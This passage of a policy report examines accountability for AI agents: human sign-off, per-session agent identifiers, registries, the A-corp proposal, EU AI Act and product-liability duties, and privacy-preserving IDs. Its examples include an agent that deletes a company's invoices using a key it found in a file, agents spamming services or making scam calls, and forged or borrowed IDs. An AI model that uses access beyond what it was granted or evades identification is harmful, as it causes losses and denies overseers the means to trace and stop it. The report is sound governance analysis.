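Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, an article promoting IBM's identity software, warns that agents which impersonate a person by reusing their token shift liability onto people who never approved the action. If an agent used Alice's token, the log entry would show only her name, and she would have to explain it using a transcript that her employer might control.

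### A named human for every change

One position treats the agent as a tool and holds a person answerable for whatever it does. The Linux kernel's sign-off rule is an example. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) traces the same view in legal scholarship to Jack Balkin, who argued that when a robot causes harm, the main question is how to divide rights and duties among people.

The best argument for this rule is that penalties work on people. A person or company can pay compensation and has a reason to check the agent's work and limit its permissions beforehand. The rule also works when nobody can tell which model was running, and it removes the excuse that "the agent did it".

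Its main weakness is that one person may have too many changes to review. If Alice's agents made 200 changes a day and each took ten minutes to review, she would need about 33 hours to review one day's work. She would probably approve most of them unread, and punishing her for a mistake would not give her more time to review.

A defender of the rule can reply that Alice should run fewer agents, which is fair if she decides how many to run. If her employer sets the target, naming her mainly protects the employer. The rule is fairest when the named person can refuse a change or slow the work down. Otherwise, the organisation should answer for the change.

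### An identifier for each agent

The other position accepts that people can't review everything done in their name, and gives agents identifiers linked to a responsible party. It goes back to Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, who compare such an identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's own maintenance and incident history. They assign one to each "instance", roughly what this report calls a session. If CodeHelper had passed the tidying job to BucketScout, its ID might look like this:

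```
identifier:      codehelper-3.1:tidying-2e9f
provider:        <CodeHelper's maker>
system card:     <tests and known weaknesses>
past incidents:  <address of a database>
created by:      none
created:         bucketscout-1.0:job-88c1
user:            withheld
```

Every session of that version has the same part before the colon in its identifier, and the part after the colon is unique to each session. The provider would issue the identifier, and the agent would send it with each request to a service.

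Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming several online services. Each service can cancel the agent's access token, but that doesn't stop the agent elsewhere. If the agent had an ID, the provider would receive several complaints about the same session and could shut that session down. In another scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police follow the "created by" links back to the user. The police could also trace network addresses, so Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs might only save time in this case.

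An ID is useful only if services can verify it. An attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the service, invent one in a provider's name, or attach someone else's ID to their own agent. Encryption and signatures deal with the first two attacks, but preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and each output. Otherwise, an innocent user could face an accusation they lack the expertise to challenge, so Chan and colleagues say IDs probably shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation.

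Users can also avoid links between sessions, for example by copying a conversation into a new one. People who run their own models have no provider to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials in areas where agents can do a lot of harm, such as large payments. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a lower limit on requests.

### Later proposals for registries

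*AICID* (2026) proposes a public registry of AI systems that write scientific papers. A human operator would have to register each one by logging in with an ORCID, an identifier for researchers. If a paper contained fabricated data, readers could use the ORCID to find the person responsible. But the login proves only that someone controls an ORCID account, so the registry would also have to check who owns it.

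*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that many proposed identifiers show only that an agent took part. It proposes linking each registered agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority. Unlike a name alone, those documents could help Alice's company determine whether CodeHelper had permission to make the deletion.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which divides AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They consider thick identity necessary because owners can't foresee or control everything their agents do, so the law will also have to give the agents themselves a reason to behave.

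Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. The human owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager can give other AIs limited permission to act for the company.
3. Contracts and other formal acts count as the company's only if they carry its certificate, which leads back to the owner.
4. If the company causes harm, it pays from its own assets, including the money and computing power its AIs need for their goals.

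Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to protect these assets by choosing and supervising other AIs carefully. Badly run A-corps would run out of money, and the survivors would respond to fines and damages much as ordinary companies do.

The certificate works better for contracts than for accidents, because an agent doesn't need one to cause damage. Alice's agent needed only the key it found in a file. For the certificate to matter, the storage service would have had to demand one for every deletion. An A-corp with little money would also have little to lose, unless the law required it to hold insurance or made its owner pay any damages it couldn't cover.

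The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a company can keep a session identifier as evidence while a human or an organisation remains answerable. They disagree about whether the law should also penalise the agent. For the deleted invoices, a penalty on the employer would have been enough, because the employer could have prevented the loss by limiting one key. The case for A-corps is stronger for agents that run for months without close supervision.

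### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's duties on logs and serious incidents apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The rest are part of products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that tidies a small company's cloud account probably wouldn't.

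The EU postponed most of these duties in an amending regulation of July 8, 2026, published in its law database, EUR-Lex. In the table, "deployer" is the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system, such as Alice's employer.

| Duty | Who must comply | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Providers | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risks and monitoring | December 2, 2027, for Annex III; August 2, 2028, for regulated products |
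| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | The same dates |
| Human oversight (Article 26) | Deployers | Assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority | The same dates |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers | Report within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026, but see below |

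None of these rules requires a log to identify an agent's session, its requester or its configuration. The European Commission's *Article 12*, an official copy of the logging rule, lists compulsory fields only for certain biometric identification systems. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match, but the list has no field for an agent.

The retention rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers only logs under the provider's control, and the European Commission's *Article 26* has the same limit for deployers. If a high-risk agent ran on Alice's laptop, her employer might therefore have to keep logs that the provider never received.

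The incident-reporting rule applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little practical effect until then. After that, providers will have to report as soon as they establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between their system and the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows an incomplete first report, so a provider needn't finish the investigation before the deadline.

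To protect evidence, the same article requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Editing an agent's instructions to see whether the fault disappears could fall under this rule.

Some duties apply beyond high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must also report serious incidents. Under the amending regulation, the EU's AI Office can order companies to retain data when it supervises an AI system whose provider also developed the underlying model. Such an order could preserve an agent's logs after an incident, but not a session identifier that nobody had recorded.

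Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the requirement doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with other machines. CodeHelper could therefore call the storage service without disclosing that it was an agent.

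A high-risk agent may still need better tracing than Article 12 explicitly requires. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that such agents can't currently meet the Act's main requirements if their behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The paper's conclusion is a legal interpretation, and companies have few official standards to test it against. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

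### Compensation for faulty software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers software, including AI, and according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. ActuIA explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand can be liable, so the customer doesn't have to establish whose model the agent uses.

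The directive would not help Alice's employer recover the cost of the invoices, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. Alice herself might have a claim if she had bought CodeHelper for her home computer and it had deleted her family photos, because consumers will be able to claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

Alice would still have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, once she had presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court could order the provider to hand over relevant evidence. The provider could also request evidence from her, such as the transcript showing what she had asked the agent to do.

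The official text, EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), then allows several presumptions, which the provider can try to rebut:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The provider fails to disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
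| An obvious malfunction causes the damage during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but Alice shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The presumption for withheld evidence covers only evidence the provider has, so it does not apply to a provider that never logged the session. The presumption for complex products partly closes this gap, because Alice could argue that the lack of records made her case too hard to prove. A provider with a good log would also have a better chance of rebutting a presumption. The directive therefore gives providers a reason to keep detailed records without requiring them to identify each session.

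Version records also matter because a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, while it still controls the software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If CodeHelper updated itself overnight, Alice would want to show which version deleted the photos.

Each EU country has to turn the directive into national law. On December 4, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Austrian consumers may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

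For a loss like the deleted invoices, companies will mostly depend on contracts and national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for one after recent incidents with agents. Part of this debate is about harm during testing, before a product is on sale, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes lawmakers as split over bringing the rules back.

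### The United States, China and Singapore

In the United States, NIST's concept paper on agent identity only proposes a project and is not binding. But California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that someone else was at fault, so evidence about the configuration would remain useful.

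Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers electronic contracts. Under it, a record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. If CodeHelper had signed a contract with Alice's key, the key would be evidence against her, but she could respond with the session's transcript.

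China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require files to contain hidden data that identifies the service provider and the piece of content. Neither requires a log to show which agent session deleted a storage bucket.

Singapore's guidance comes closest to the second position. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends giving agents identities that organisations can trace to someone responsible. The framework is voluntary.

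### What could services learn about Alice?

Better identifiers would also make it easier to track the people who use agents. In Flanagan's example, an agent looks for a flight that suits its user's medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request would reveal much more than a record of visits to airline websites. Like the trace identifiers in audit records, a shared agent identifier could let services combine such details.

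Chan and colleagues recognise that, under their own proposal, services could use an agent's ID to track it between websites, as advertisers use cookies to track people. A company that knew an agent's habits could also try to influence what the agent bought for its user. These risks remain even if the ID contains no name, because the agent's activity may reveal who the user is.

**A different identifier for each service**, which Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest for audit records, would make this harder. Suppose Alice's personal agent contacts an airline and a clinic. Its provider could calculate each identifier from a secret, the session and the service's name:

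```
airline:  hash(secret, session, "airline")  =  7d20...
clinic:   hash(secret, session, "clinic")   =  b94e...
```

The airline and the clinic couldn't match these identifiers. If the agent malfunctioned, each could still report its own identifier to the provider, which could trace both to the same session and stop it. Incident response would be little worse, as long as the provider cooperated.

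Even with separate identifiers, the two services could match Alice by her name and email address, since she would probably give both services the same ones. The provider could also link her identifiers, as could a thief who copied its records. Separate identifiers are most useful for services that don't otherwise need to know who she is.

**Disclosing only the necessary facts** lets an agent prove its authority without naming the person behind it. For example, an issuer could add a random value to each fact about Alice's agent, hash each fact separately, and sign the hashes. The agent could then prove to a hotel website that it may spend up to €300, while keeping the other facts hidden.

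If an agent showed two websites the same signature, they could link the visits, so it would need a new credential each time or a zero-knowledge proof. A website could also refuse to serve agents that didn't disclose more. Only competition or the law can limit which facts a website demands, because cryptography only limits what an agent has to reveal to prove a given fact. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach extra information to IDs once they exist, and warn that a recipient can pass on whatever it learns.

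**Pseudonyms that a court can lift** are the best of these replies when someone has suffered serious harm. The registry Arbel and colleagues propose would reveal an A-corp's owner only under legal process. With such a registry, the matplotlib maintainer could have sought the operator's name through a court, and the name would not have had to be public from the start.

But he first needed someone to stop the agent, and a registry could have forwarded that request without revealing a name. Requiring operators to answer urgent messages would often help a victim more than publishing a list of operators. If the operator didn't reply, the registry could suspend the agent's ID, although this would stop the agent only at services that checked IDs.

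The registry would still hold sensitive information. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal such a database and that governments could force a company to reveal its users. Two organisations in different countries could each hold half of the information needed to identify an operator, so neither could do it alone. This would slow urgent investigations, but the delay is acceptable if the registry can forward a shutdown request immediately. A court could also identify the wrong person if someone had used a stolen or borrowed ID.

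### Who should run the registry?

Providers could start registering agents soonest because they already have customer accounts and can create an identifier for each session. But a provider may be a defendant in the same dispute, and could benefit from losing a record. It also can't register agents that people run on their own models.

A government could make registration compulsory and punish false entries, as it does with companies. The EU already plans a database of high-risk AI systems, and its AI Act prohibits public bodies from using unregistered systems of the types it lists. That database covers systems, not single sessions, so it would not have identified Alice's tidying run. A government register of every session would give officials a detailed record of what people do with their agents, and it would be hard to enforce against operators abroad.

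An independent non-profit would avoid some of these conflicts. Chan and colleagues suggest a service for people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues certificates to websites. Such a service could be cheap and open to everyone, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, without establishing who the applicant is. An agent registry that worked the same way could provide a stable pseudonym and a contact address, but it might have no real name to give a court.

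The most practical arrangement would probably be for providers to issue session identifiers and for an independent body to issue them for self-run agents, with both required to forward complaints. Only operators of agents that can do serious harm, such as by making large payments, would have to verify their names. Alice's employer could then keep her name in its own records and give the storage service the company's contact details.

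### Anonymous open-source contributors

Open-source projects often accept work from people whose legal names they don't know. A contributor may want to hide from a harasser or keep a side project secret from an employer. If projects accepted agent-written code only with a registered ID, contributors who ran their own models would have to use a commercial provider, reveal their names or stop contributing.

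Such a rule would also be easy to avoid. Someone running a model on their own computer could remove the labels and submit the code as their own work, so the rule would mainly take privacy away from honest contributors.

A maintainer usually needs to reach the contributor, see their earlier work and block them if necessary. A long-standing pseudonym with its own signing key allows all of this, and the contributor can use the same key to answer for an agent's changes. A pseudonym provides less protection against someone who builds a good reputation before adding malicious code, and it leaves people harmed by the code without a named person to sue. For sensitive code, a project could require a second reviewer whose identity it has verified.

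A consumer can usually be compensated without learning the volunteer's name. The Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product can still be liable if the software is defective. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act also excludes many open-source AI systems, though not those sold as high-risk. If Alice's employer sold a billing program containing an anonymous contributor's faulty code, an injured consumer could claim against the employer without finding out who wrote the code.
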